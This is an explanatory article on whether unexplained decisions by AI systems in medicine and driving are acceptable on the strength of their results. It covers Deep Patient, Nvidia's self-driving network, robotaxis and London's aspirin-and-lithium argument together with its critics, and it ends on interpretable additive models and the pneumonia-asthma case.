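# Unexplained decisions by AI in medicine and driving: when effective behaviour is acceptable without an explanation

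## What an unexplained decision is, and which systems make them

An unexplained decision is an output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system that no one, including the developer, can explain. Some systems that read medical scans, estimate a patient's risk of illness or drive cars perform well when measured but make such decisions. Engineers call these systems black boxes, or opaque systems, because people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow how one leads to the other. The question of whether to use them anyway reached the general public in 2016 and 2017, largely through two experiments, one in a New York hospital and one on New Jersey roads.

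### Deep Patient and Nvidia's car

In *Deep Patient*, Miotto, Li and colleagues (2016) used the records of about 700,000 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York to train a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting a large set of numbers. They blanked out random parts of each record and had the network fill them in, without naming any disease as the target. The network learned to compress each patient's record into 500 values. A second, more conventional program used those values to estimate the patient's chance of being newly diagnosed with each of 78 diseases within a year. The team tested the system on 76,214 other patients by making predictions from their records up to the end of 2013 and checking them against their 2014 diagnoses.

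The team's main measure was the chance that a patient who went on to get a disease scored higher than one who did not, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Deep Patient averaged 0.773, against 0.659 for the same prediction method applied to the raw records. Doctors find schizophrenia very hard to predict, yet Deep Patient reached 0.853 for it, and Joel Dudley, who led the group, could not explain why. "We can build these models," he told the journalist Will Knight in MIT Technology Review's *The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI* (2017), "but we don't know how they work."

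Some of the excitement about these results is unwarranted. A more ordinary method using only the raw records also found a signal for schizophrenia, scoring 0.791, and the network improved on it. In *Demystifying the Black Box That Is AI*, Dudley spoke to Scientific American of 90 diseases and "very high accuracy". The paper covers 78 diseases, and its accuracy of 0.929 makes the system look better than it is, because most people do not get any given disease in a year and "no" is nearly always the right answer. The F-score, which combines the share of alarms that were right with the share of cases caught, averaged 0.181 out of 1. For a disease with that score, the system raises mostly false alarms or misses most cases.

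The car came from the chip maker Nvidia. For *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) recorded about 72 hours of people driving, mostly in New Jersey, and paired each video frame with the driver's steering at that moment. A network learned from these pairs to turn the picture from one front camera into a steering command, without anyone telling it what a lane marking was. On a typical drive from the company's office to a nearby town, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another. The remaining 2% amounts to about twelve human interventions an hour, at the six seconds the engineers allowed for each one in their simulator. The car also drove ten miles on a divided highway without an intervention. Knight wrote that the network controlled the brakes too, but the engineers describe only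 steering.

They could not say which parts of the network found the road and which parts steered, and they listed better pictures of its internal steps as future work. A year later, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to highlight the parts of the image that most influenced the steering. The highlighted parts were sensible ones, such as lane lines, parked cars and bushes along the verge. An engineer can learn from this which parts of the scene mattered, but why the wheel turned by a particular amount is still unexplained.

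Neither system was in routine use. Miotto and colleagues describe hospital deployment only as a future scenario, although Brandt, in *Deep Learning*, a press item on Mount Sinai's website, says the hospital was already using the system. Nvidia's engineers wrote in 2017 that their car needed "major improvements" before it could do without human intervention. A product already on sale made the matter urgent. In May 2016 a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, hit a truck in Florida that it had failed to detect, and the Tesla's driver died. In July, MIT Technology Review published *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*.

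### Why a trained network gives no reasons

Nvidia's engineers could print out every number in their network, but the nature of those numbers made the network's decisions hard to explain.

A camera frame reaches the network as a grid of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by its own adjustable numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed formula to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. After nine layers, the network outputs one number, which sets how sharply the car turns. During training, software compares that number with what the human driver did and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many frames until the errors are small. Nobody writes any rules during this process, and Bojarski and colleagues say that avoiding a collection of "if, then, else" rules was a main motive for the project.

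A doctor using a paper scoring chart might add two points for age over 65 and one for high blood pressure. Every number on the chart has a stated meaning, so if the total is high, the doctor can say which points made it high. The 250,000 weights in Nvidia's network have no stated meanings. How much any one weight matters depends on the values of many others, because each layer works on mixtures produced by the layer before it. An engineer should not expect to find one weight that means "the road bends left", because a left turn results from a very large number of small contributions.

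Deep Patient is bigger, with 41,072 kinds of record entry feeding three layers of 500 units each, which works out to about 21 million weights. Decision trees make the final prediction. People can usually read decision trees, but these branch on 500 values that nobody has a name for.

In one sense, each output has a complete explanation. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that an honest explanation would trace every firing of every node in the network, but that no human could interpret it. Regina Barzilay of MIT, who works on a network that reads mammograms, however, called the black box problem "a myth" in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine* (2019), partly because researchers have plenty of methods for interpreting a network's results. Such methods exist, but whether they identify what actually caused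 an output is contested.

### Four kinds of not knowing

"We don't know how it works" can mean at least four things. A person may not know which patterns the model relies on across all its cases, why it gave a particular output for this patient or at this junction, how its makers built and tested it, or when it will fail. People switch between these meanings when they argue, which matters because the remedies differ.

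Whether outsiders know how a system was built and tested depends on what its makers disclose. Tesla had not revealed precisely how Autopilot worked at the time of the Florida crash, but a company can fix that by publishing the details. Miotto and colleagues published an account of their network, which shows that it received a count of how often each laboratory test appeared in the record, but not the test's result. A physician who assumed that a diabetes warning rested on blood sugar readings would be wrong, and could learn this from the published account without examining the network's internal workings.

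People can also know when a system will fail without knowing its reasons. Deep Patient did badly on high blood pressure and on diabetes without complications, scoring below 0.6 on the ranking measure. Miotto and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because doctors usually screen for these conditions with tests at routine check-ups, so the number of tests alone does little to separate the sick from the healthy. The team could therefore warn users not to rely on those predictions, even though it could not explain any of the good ones. Nvidia's engineers were in a weaker position. They knew roughly what their network responded to, but they were still looking for ways to verify that it would work reliably in conditions they had not tried.

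An unexplained decision, strictly, lacks only the reasons for this output. Everything else about the system may be on file.

### The systems in use in 2026

Deep Patient and Nvidia's car remained research projects, but other systems that learn from examples are now used on patients and on public roads. For the person affected, the most important distinction is between assistive and autonomous use. In assistive use, a person reviews each output or supervises the system as it runs. In autonomous use, the system's output takes effect without that oversight.

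By April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration had approved software that finds signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and signs of stroke in CT scans, according to MIT Technology Review's *How a gaming chip could someday save your life* (2018). A radiologist usually sees the software's mark or score next to the scan and can disagree with it. But some retinal screening systems work autonomously, giving the clinic a result of "refer" or "do not refer" without an eye specialist looking at the photograph first.

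Risk scores are closer to Deep Patient. Software uses the patient's record to calculate a number, such as the chance that someone on a ward will deteriorate overnight. A nurse or doctor sees the number, often as an alert, and may dismiss it; the patient usually sees nothing. When there is an alert, this is ordinary assistive use. But a patient whose score is wrongly low sets off no alert, so staff have nothing to overrule.

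Tools built on language models, the networks behind chatbots, draft notes from recorded consultations, summarise records and answer clinicians' questions. The clinician can read the text and correct any errors he or she notices. MIT Technology Review's *Nobody knows how AI works* (2024) describes an AI tool that summarised an interview about a physical disability as a conversation about autism. A clinical summary could contain the same kind of error, though this example comes from outside medicine. The person who held the conversation would spot it at once, but a colleague who read only the summary a month later probably would not. These tools also give reasons on request, but those reasons are another output and may not be what caused the first.

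How much of a self-driving car's behaviour goes unexplained depends partly on its design. A modular system divides driving into separate parts for seeing, predicting and planning, so an engineer can check after a crash whether the software detected a truck and what path it planned. The parts may still contain neural networks, and the engineer may be unable to explain why one of them missed the truck. End-to-end driving replaces the parts with one trained network that maps sensor data to a driving path or, in Nvidia's early version, to steering alone. A network called ALVINN steered a car on public roads in 1989, and a small radio-controlled forerunner of Nvidia's car drove about 20 metres between crashes in difficult terrain. Bojarski and colleagues argued that a single network would eventually drive better, because engineers choose the intermediate steps in a modular system partly to make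 them easy for people to interpret. Karl Iagnemma, founder of the driverless taxi firm nuTonomy, told MIT Technology Review in 2016 that end-to-end training produces "a fairly inscrutable function".

On the road, the assistive case is the supervised driving system. The best known is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, which several European countries have provisionally approved. The Dutch vehicle authority RDW states that a car with this system "is not self-driving" and that the driver remains responsible. The system's output reaches the driver as a movement of the car that has already begun. The driver can overrule it at any moment with the wheel or the brake. Under the Dutch approval, drivers need not hold the wheel but must be able to take over immediately, as Dutch News reported in *Dutch are first in EU to approve Tesla’s FSD driver support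 tech* (2026). Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, a British vehicle assessor, told WardsAuto that it is difficult to resume control after long stretches of reduced engagement, and that the system can create a false sense of security. Drivers also get less practice at intervening as the system improves. RDW has since approved stricter monitoring of the driver's attention, with hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*.

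A driverless taxi has no such supervisor. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to state data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). A passenger can ask the car to pull over, and remote staff can advise a car that is stuck, but nobody reviews a manoeuvre before the car makes it. Outsiders overrule the cars afterwards, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after three of them drove into a construction zone (*Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти*, in the Bulgarian newspaper Сега, 2026). Private owners may soon be in the passenger's position. Tesla has begun offering its Cybercab to invited buyers near Austin, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Assisted Driving (TAD) lands approval in Italy, its 12th EU country*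 (2026), and that car has no steering wheel or pedals that an owner could use to overrule it.

### The decision and its order

A hospital purchasing committee, a licensing authority or a court hearing a claim for damages may have to decide whether to accept one of these systems' decisions based on its results, without knowing its reasons. The decision may be whether to let the system act or whether to let one of its past decisions stand.

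It helps to start with what an explanation would be for, since a patient weighing up surgery and an engineer repairing a fault need different things, and good results may satisfy one but not the other. The next step is to ask whether an interpretable model, one simple or structured enough for a person to follow, would do the job as well. If it would, the case for a black box is weak. If not, the black box needs evidence that it is effective where people will use it, followed by a deliberate search for faults that good averages can hide. Only then is it worth asking what would be added by a post hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the decision. Some errors will still get through, so the last step is to decide in advance how far they can spread, who will watch for them and what an investigator will have to work with.

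## What an explanation is needed for, and whether good results can replace it

People want an explanation of a system's decision for at least five reasons: to predict when the system will fail, correct its faults, let a patient consent or object, hold someone responsible, or learn something new. Good results can replace an explanation for only some of these purposes.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025) reviews 34 publications on medicine, spanning six years, and finds no consensus on how much explanations matter and no movement towards one. It also finds that many writers who demand explanations confuse a system that gives no reasons with one that decides alone. The review argues against autonomous black boxes, but finds the case against black boxes that don't decide alone much weaker.

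### What could serve instead of an explanation

A structural engineer can work out what load would break a bridge before anyone builds it, because she knows how steel behaves and which forces will act on the bridge. Nobody can do this for a trained network, so its developers have to test it under many conditions and note where its accuracy drops. For cases that resemble the tested ones, testing may be more useful than an explanation, since it measures failure directly. It is much less useful for conditions that nobody tried. If a developer has tested a retinal screening system with ten models of camera, a clinic that owns a different model has to guess how accurate the system will be or run its own test.

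Faults are harder to correct without an explanation. In October 2018 Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max 8, crashed, killing 189 people. Software that adjusted the plane's angle relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software pushed the nose down as if the plane were climbing too steeply. To repair the software, engineers needed to know that one bad reading could cause this reaction, and they could find out because people had designed the software. When a trained network fails, developers can add examples of the failure to its training data, train it again and check whether it still fails. That often works, but they cannot be sure whether they have removed the cause or only fixed the cases they thought of.

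Before agreeing to a treatment, a patient needs to know its likely benefits, its risks and the alternatives, and measured results can supply most of this. Doctors already treat conditions with no known cause, and their patients are still considered able to consent. To object to an AI system's conclusion, however, a patient needs something to dispute. If the system finds disease in a photograph of her retina, she can ask an eye specialist to examine the eye. But if it gives her a high risk of attempting suicide next year, no examination today can show whether it is right. She might argue that it gave too much weight to an old episode, but only if someone can tell her what the prediction was based on.

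Holding someone responsible for the use of an AI system does not always require an explanation of its decisions. *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (Durán and Jongsma, 2021) observes that doctors answer for how they use MRI scanners even though they could not fully explain how one works. A court can ask who chose the system, on what evidence, and whether the hospital used it for the task its makers had tested it on. These questions can be answered without knowing why the network produced its output. The individual doctor is in a more awkward position, because she may be liable for following a wrong output when she had no way to spot the error, and if she overrides the system, she has no reasoning to argue against. Good results help her only to the extent that she knows how often the system is wrong about patients like the one she is treating.

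Someone who wants to learn needs an explanation, however good the results are. Deep Patient ranked patients well by their chance of developing schizophrenia, but psychiatrists learned nothing from its results about how the illness begins. A more readable model might not have helped much either. In one model of hospital readmission, a negative cocaine test in a patient's record was associated with a higher chance of returning to hospital. A doctor can see this in the model without knowing what to do about it, because the model shows correlations, not causes. A hospital that only wants to find sick patients earlier doesn't need this kind of knowledge.

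### London's argument from aspirin and lithium

The best-known argument for putting results first comes from the philosopher Alex John London, who published it in 2019. It has five premises:

1. People expect experts to explain their decisions because in some fields, such as structural engineering, experts know the causes at work well enough to do so.
2. Medicine is not such a field. Doctors often use effective treatments without knowing why they work.
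3. Theories about why a treatment should work have often been wrong, and patients have suffered for it.
4. A careful trial can show that a treatment helps, whether or not anyone knows how.
5. A less accurate system misses more disease or leads to more needless tests, so preferring it because people can follow it may harm patients.

London concludes that nobody should require, as a general rule, that medical AI be explainable.

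The expectation in the first premise is at least as old as Aristotle, who thought that a true craft included a theory of why its methods worked. But he also thought that practitioners with experience often did better than people who knew only the theory. Such practitioners might have learned that chicken keeps people healthy without knowing that this was because it is a lean meat. London illustrates the second premise with aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium, which has stabilized patients' moods for more than half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

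London's evidence for the third premise is the most persuasive part of the argument. It comes from cases in which a doctor who asked for an explanation of a treatment would have received a good one. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return, but a series of trials showed that this theory was false. Researchers had reasons to hope that beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A would protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a large trial people who took high doses had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, even though someone had a theory of how each of them would work.

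Some philosophers reject the fourth premise. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (Mattioli and Pelillo, 2026) describes the view of Federica Russo and Jon Williamson that a claim about causes in medicine needs support from both a statistical link and a plausible mechanism, because a statistical link alone may be a coincidence or have some third cause. This worry is reasonable for records of past patients but weaker for randomised trials, which assign treatment by chance so that the groups differ only by luck in everything else. It also applies mainly to systems that recommend treatments. A diagnosis from a retinal photograph is only that the eye has the disease, and an examination can confirm that without any theory of causes.

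The fifth premise led London to his most quoted remark, that a blanket preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), who disagree with him, cite it in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*. London called the preference lethal only if nobody can show that simplicity benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy. In exchange for giving up explanations, he wanted regulators to limit each system to the specific tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as a drug's label lists the illnesses it is for. He also wanted researchers to compare each system with current care in trials that measure patients' health before hospitals adopt it, and hospitals to keep checking it afterwards. Without these conditions, his argument would justify using any system that scored well on its developer's own data.

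### Where a model differs from a drug

Lithium is the same drug in every hospital and does not change over time, although patients respond to it differently and doctors have to judge whether it will also help someone older or sicker than the people in the trial. By contrast, a model's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a new scanner or serves a different population, or when the developer updates the model. Durán and Jongsma give the example of Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, which was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

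London's own description of neural networks weakens the comparison with drugs. He notes that a small change in a seemingly unrelated part of the data can change which features a network relies on, and that training the same design from different starting values can produce a different model. A trial in one hospital is therefore evidence about one version of the system in that kind of hospital. The comparison can still hold, but it implies expensive repeated testing. A drug company that changed its formula every few months would have to keep proving that the new tablets worked, and a developer who relies on results instead of reasons should expect to do the same.

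The philosopher Berman Chan found a different weakness in 2023. Nobody knows how lithium works, but a doctor who prescribes it knows why she chose it for this patient. The patient has unstable moods, and the doctor recalls that lithium helped such people in trials. She can also check whether the people in those trials were of a similar age, and if the patient were unlike them, she might choose something else. When a black box recommends a treatment, the doctor may know how likely it is to succeed, but she does not know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation.

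Chan's distinction is correct, and supporters of black boxes who mention lithium often overlook it. How much it matters depends on what else the doctor can find out. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* replies that she can compare her patient with the people whose data trained the system, just as she would with the people in a drug trial. She can do this if the developer has published a description of them. Test results for patients of the same age and sex as hers would be better still, and would give her reasons for trusting the output much like her reasons for trusting lithium. But she still could not notice if the system had relied on something about this patient that she knew to be wrong, such as a mistaken entry in the record.

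### What doctors and patients lose without reasons

Hatherley and colleagues accept some black boxes in hospitals, but they argue that London is too quick to infer that an accurate system will make patients healthier. The doctor using it may ignore its output, misread it or follow it when she should not. People often reject a program's advice even after seeing it do well, a tendency psychologists call algorithm aversion. It is most common among experts in the field, people who have seen the program make a mistake and people who find it opaque. A slightly less accurate system that doctors understand and use could therefore help more patients than a better one that they ignore.

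Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors do not always want the most accurate system. In a study they cite, some pathologists wanted an AI tool only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge themselves, and one said it did not have to be very accurate. Such a user may care more about why the tool picked out an area than about how often it is right. Hatherley and colleagues think that even if the preference for understandable systems is only a prejudice, developers who want anyone to use their products have to take it into account.

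This is a good argument for measuring what happens to patients, but a less convincing one for explanations, because the same measurement could show that the black box does better even though some doctors ignore it. London had already asked for trials that measure this. The argument also has little force where a system acts autonomously, since no doctor is there to ignore it. And some doctors make the opposite mistake of trusting the system too much. Mattioli and Pelillo warn of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's advice because it is usually right, and a doctor with this habit may stop looking for an accurate black box's mistakes.

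Hatherley and colleagues also separate explaining a judgement from justifying it. An explanation describes how someone reached a judgement, and a justification gives grounds for thinking it a good one. A doctor might truthfully explain that she suspected a blood clot because her last patient had one, but that wouldn't justify her suspicion. When a radiologist disagrees with a system, she needs grounds for thinking that it might be right. Learning which part of the image influenced the system may not provide them, but its record on similar images might.

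Chan is more concerned with the conversation between doctor and patient. He argues that good care has to be effective and respect the patient's dignity and autonomy, and that all of this requires a doctor who can explain a diagnosis or a recommendation. A patient who receives a frightening diagnosis may refuse to believe it, and an explanation can persuade her to begin treatment in time. A patient who suffers badly from the side effects of chemotherapy may stop treatment unless she understands why her doctor chose it. Chan cites some evidence for this from research in the 1990s, which found that patients were more likely to keep to their treatment if their doctors answered all their questions.

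Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch reached a similar conclusion in 2021 by a different argument. If a system becomes more accurate than doctors, they argue, doctors will have a professional duty to follow it. But in patient-centred medicine the doctor and the patient are supposed to decide together, by sharing information and working out which option fits the patient's life. A doctor who has to follow a system she cannot understand can contribute little to that discussion beyond reporting the recommendation, because she cannot say what would have changed it.

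Durán and Jongsma reply that part of the trouble comes from how developers design the output. Suppose a system recommends the treatment that extends life the most, but a patient would rather have less pain. Even if the system were fully explained, it would still ignore her wishes if it offered only that treatment. If it listed several treatments with the risks and side effects of each, she would be free to choose, even if the system were a black box. In their view, the doctor has to be able to explain the treatments, but not necessarily the program.

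That answer works well for choices between treatments, but less well for a diagnosis. A patient who asks why her doctor thinks she has cancer might hear that the system is right about nine times in ten. This is honest and useful, but every other patient with a positive result would hear the same thing, and it contains nothing specific to her.

Chan allows two exceptions. A doctor may use a black box for a patient in a desperate situation who has little to lose and who consents. A doctor may also use one as a "co-pilot", as a writer uses a spellchecker, if she can confirm each suggestion herself. This second exception covers much of what hospitals already do, since a radiologist can check the spot that the software marked. It does not cover a system like Deep Patient, because doctors cannot confirm from a patient's record a prediction that they could not have made themselves. Chan accepts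 that such predictions are a large part of these systems' appeal. His rule would remove most of that benefit, and London's supporters would want to know how many patients would be worse off as a result.

### Reliability as a reason to believe

Durán and Jongsma use a general account they call computational reliabilism to explain why a doctor may believe an output that nobody can explain. On this account, someone has good reason to believe a result if it came from a process that gives correct results most of the time. In their example, if a system that calculates chemotherapy doses has proved reliable, the medical staff are justified in believing that the next dose is right, even though none of them could retrace the calculation.

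They adopt four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations. Developers should check the model's answers against known solutions and real-world data. They should also vary its assumptions to see whether its results depend on arbitrary choices made in building it. The methods behind the model should have a track record, including failures, and experts in the field should have judged the model sound. A hospital can look for all four signs without knowing how the model reaches its answers.

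The formal version of the theory is weaker than the example suggests. It requires only that a reliable system be more likely to give trustworthy results next time than an unreliable one that has been right so far by luck. A system that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time would meet this requirement when compared with one that guesses, but nobody should use it to make decisions about chemotherapy. The theory explains why a good record is a reason for belief, but it doesn't specify how good the record has to be.

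Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. If a second program produces a post hoc explanation of the first, the user needs a reason to believe the second program, which may be just as opaque. This is a strong objection to post hoc explanations, but it does not apply to interpretable models, such as a paper scoring chart, because they need no second program to describe them. Durán and Jongsma are not quite consistent about transparency. They introduce reliabilism as a theory that does not require it, but later call it necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.

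Durán and Jongsma's critics noticed the problem. In *Response to our reviewers*, the two write that the most prominent worry their commentators shared was about the merits of reliabilism, especially as an alternative to transparency. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) found some of the arguments compelling but still saw reasons for fear, the first being that a person can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it.

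Durán and Jongsma had described this gap themselves. Suppose a reliable system warns that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for the first symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never develop the infection. Both groups believe the system and can defend their choice. They disagree about which mistake would be worse, and no amount of accuracy can settle that. Durán and Jongsma therefore want a doctor to weigh each result before anyone acts on it. This limits what their theory can justify, because when a system acts autonomously, someone must have weighed the two mistakes in advance for every patient, for instance by choosing the score at which the system refers someone.

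Reliability is also a property of a process, not of a single output. If a system is right 95 times in 100, a doctor has good reason to believe its next answer, but 5 answers in 100 will still be wrong. The system's track record can't help her tell which ones, because it is the same for every answer. An explanation might help her spot some of them, if it is true.

### The charge of a double standard

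Doctors and drivers cannot fully explain their decisions either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) collects evidence that people are often wrong about why they made a decision and invent plausible reasons afterwards without realising it. A loan officer may believe she turned down an applicant because of his income, when his untidy clothes put her off in the first few seconds. When someone asks for her reasons, she gives a few sentences about the facts she considered and what she was trying to achieve, and nobody asks what happened in her brain.

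Zerilli and colleagues argue that a similar account should be enough for a machine, such as which factors influenced the output and what change would have altered it. They support a right to an explanation and do not oppose transparency, but they object to proposals that would hold machines to a standard no person meets. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent AI in fields such as medicine, even if it was less accurate. If the reasoning of the doctors who use the AI is no easier to inspect, patients would lose accuracy and gain little.

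The psychological part of this charge has some support. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports research by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and his colleagues, who think people object to unexplained algorithms more than to unexplained human decisions because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double standard argument to two premises. The first is that opaque AI is at least as transparent as a human decision-maker. The second is that, if so, it is a mistake to worry that AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects the second premise, and it does look weak. If doctors are hard to inspect, this may be a misfortune that patients put up with because nobody can redesign a doctor. That does not excuse developers for building something equally hard to inspect if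 they could do better.

The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard along these lines. They point to the Boeing crash, where an account of what the software "believed" about the plane's angle would have met the standard that Zerilli and colleagues set for people, but would have left out the reliance on one sensor, which had to change. People design algorithms, so they can usually examine and alter them more easily than brains, and they bear more responsibility for them. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that the higher standard should be the default, though other considerations, such as the loss of a very useful system, may override it.

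They also doubt that there are always humanlike reasons behind a network's decisions. They imagine a network that decides whether a picture contains a dog, using 1,200 numbers that represent pixel colours. One of its decisive quantities might be x₁⁷ · (1/x₂³) · x₄ · ∛x₅, where each x is one of those numbers. This matches no ordinary belief about dogs. Someone could report that the answer would have changed if the second pixel had been blue, but that might be true of this picture and still not help predict what the network will do with the next one. A doctor's stated reasons, even if she partly invented them, usually let a colleague guess how she would treat a similar patient.

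The Boeing example supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. Engineers had designed that software, so someone could look up how it used its sensors, but nobody can find the reason for a particular turn of the wheel by looking at a trained network's weights. Günther and Kasirzadeh have shown that developers owe the public more information than a doctor does about a system's design (which sensors it uses, what data trained it and what happens if one part fails), but not that developers can supply reasons for each output.

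A driving test shows why it would be unwise to treat people and AI equally. An examiner passes a learner after watching her drive for less than an hour, without asking how her brain recognises a pedestrian. He relies heavily on what he knows about people in general, so his decision is not purely reliabilist. He knows, for example, that someone who can read road signs and park will also recognise a child in a Halloween costume. He could not assume this of a network that drove equally well for an hour. The network would need a far longer test, covering many abilities that no examiner would think to check in a human driver.

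### Patients who agree and pedestrians who do not

Most of this debate concerns medicine, and only part of it applies to driving. A patient can usually refuse a diagnosis or treatment that depends on a black box. If she accepts, she is the one who bears the risk and hopes to benefit. A passenger who books a driverless taxi also gives some form of consent, but a cyclist in the next lane does not. The cyclist may benefit if the taxi drives better than a person would, but she can avoid the risk only by staying off the road. Similarly, a driver who switches on a supervised system can accept the risk for himself but not for the people around him.

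Consent in medicine is not always real either, and some patients are in much the same position as the cyclist. A patient who never sees her risk score cannot refuse it, and if staff use scores to decide whom to see first, one patient's high score can mean a longer wait for another.

Human drivers also put people at risk without asking them. Society tolerates this because drivers must pass a test, obey traffic law and carry insurance, and the worst can go to prison. So the lack of consent does not rule out driverless cars, but it means that a public authority must accept the risk on other people's behalf and owes them a justification that a doctor does not owe a willing patient.

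Suppose driverless cars would kill 60 people a year in a city where human drivers kill 100. Forty fewer people would die, which is a very good reason to allow the cars. But some of the 60 would probably have lived if people had been driving. When a patient dies of a known side effect, the doctor can tell the family that the patient knew of the danger and accepted it for a chance of recovery. An official could not say that to the family of a pedestrian killed by a driverless car. The official could say that the streets are safer than before, but the family will also want to know why the car did not stop and whether another car would stop in the same situation.

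An explanation therefore has different uses in driving than in medicine. Nobody could read one in the second before a collision, and pedestrians are not asked for their consent. Investigators need an explanation to find the fault and decide who is responsible, and engineers need it to prevent the same failure in every other car with the same software. Where they cannot have one, the results have to be more detailed, because an average can improve while one group does worse. If the cars hit fewer people overall but more people in wheelchairs, the people in wheelchairs have a fair complaint, since they cannot opt out of the risk as a patient can decline a treatment.

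Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2019), in *Transparency As Design Publicity*, criticise reliance on post hoc explanations. They propose that an algorithm's makers publish its goal, how they measure success and their evidence that it succeeds. Although the proposal concerns algorithms in general, it would suit this situation. A pedestrian still could not refuse the risk, but she, or a group acting for her, could find out what risk the authority had accepted and object if, for instance, the maker had counted only injuries to passengers.

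## Whether an interpretable system would perform as well

London's defence of black boxes no longer holds for any task where an interpretable model is just as accurate, because a hospital can then reject the black box without harming any patient.

Many engineers doubt that an interpretable system would often perform as well, because they expect a model to lose accuracy as it becomes easier to follow. In 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, illustrated this supposed trade-off with a chart in a call for research proposals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Rudin points out that the chart has no units on its axes and isn't based on data.

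*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes two studies of the trade-off between interpretability and performance. Johansson and colleagues found that opaque combinations of models were slightly more accurate than decision trees and lists of rules on 16 classification tasks from drug research. A study of public policy problems found no direct trade-off. Because the results are mixed, a committee needs measurements from its own task.

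### Pneumonia and asthma

The best-known medical example began in the mid-1990s, when several institutions tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one set of patients, they scored 0.86 on AUC, the ranking measure on which Deep Patient averaged 0.773, while logistic regression scored 0.77. Logistic regression is an older statistical method that multiplies each fact about the patient by a fixed weight and adds up the results. On a second set of patients, the networks led by only about 0.02.

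The project also tried a program that learned readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule was true of the records because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate below that of other patients. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent asthmatic patients home instead of giving them the intensive care that was saving them.

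The networks had learned from the same kind of records, so they had probably picked up the same pattern. The researchers knew how to correct it, for instance by retraining the networks without asthmatic patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Perhaps pregnant women also received quick, aggressive treatment, and a network would recommend sending them home too. The project went ahead with logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but anyone could find the weight for asthma and change it.

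Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to the second set of patients with an additive model. An additive model works like a paper scoring chart, except that a program learns the points from data and can assign them along a curve. For a risk of death it has this form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here p is the patient's probability of dying. The left side is the log odds, a scale on which any total of points corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. β₀ is a starting score that is the same for everyone, each x is a fact such as the patient's age, and each f is a curve that turns that fact into points. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.

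If about one patient in ten dies, the pneumonia model starts with a score of −2.197. It adds about 0.35 for being 86 years old and about 1 for a temperature above 41.5°C. A patient with both, whose other points add up to zero, scores −0.847, which converts to a 30% chance of dying. A doctor can see that the fever added nearly three times as much to the score as the patient's age.

Some facts matter more in combination, so Caruana and colleagues added ten terms of the form fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), each covering a pair of facts. One of them showed that cancer raised the risk most in the youngest patients. The model had 56 terms in all, and a doctor could view each one as a graph.

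The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. Someone could repair the model by deleting that graph or redrawing it so that asthma raised the score. Other graphs showed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, probably also because they received earlier and more aggressive care. Nobody had noticed this in the 1990s. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers now believe that the neural network had learned the chest pain pattern too. The decision to reject the network therefore looks sound.

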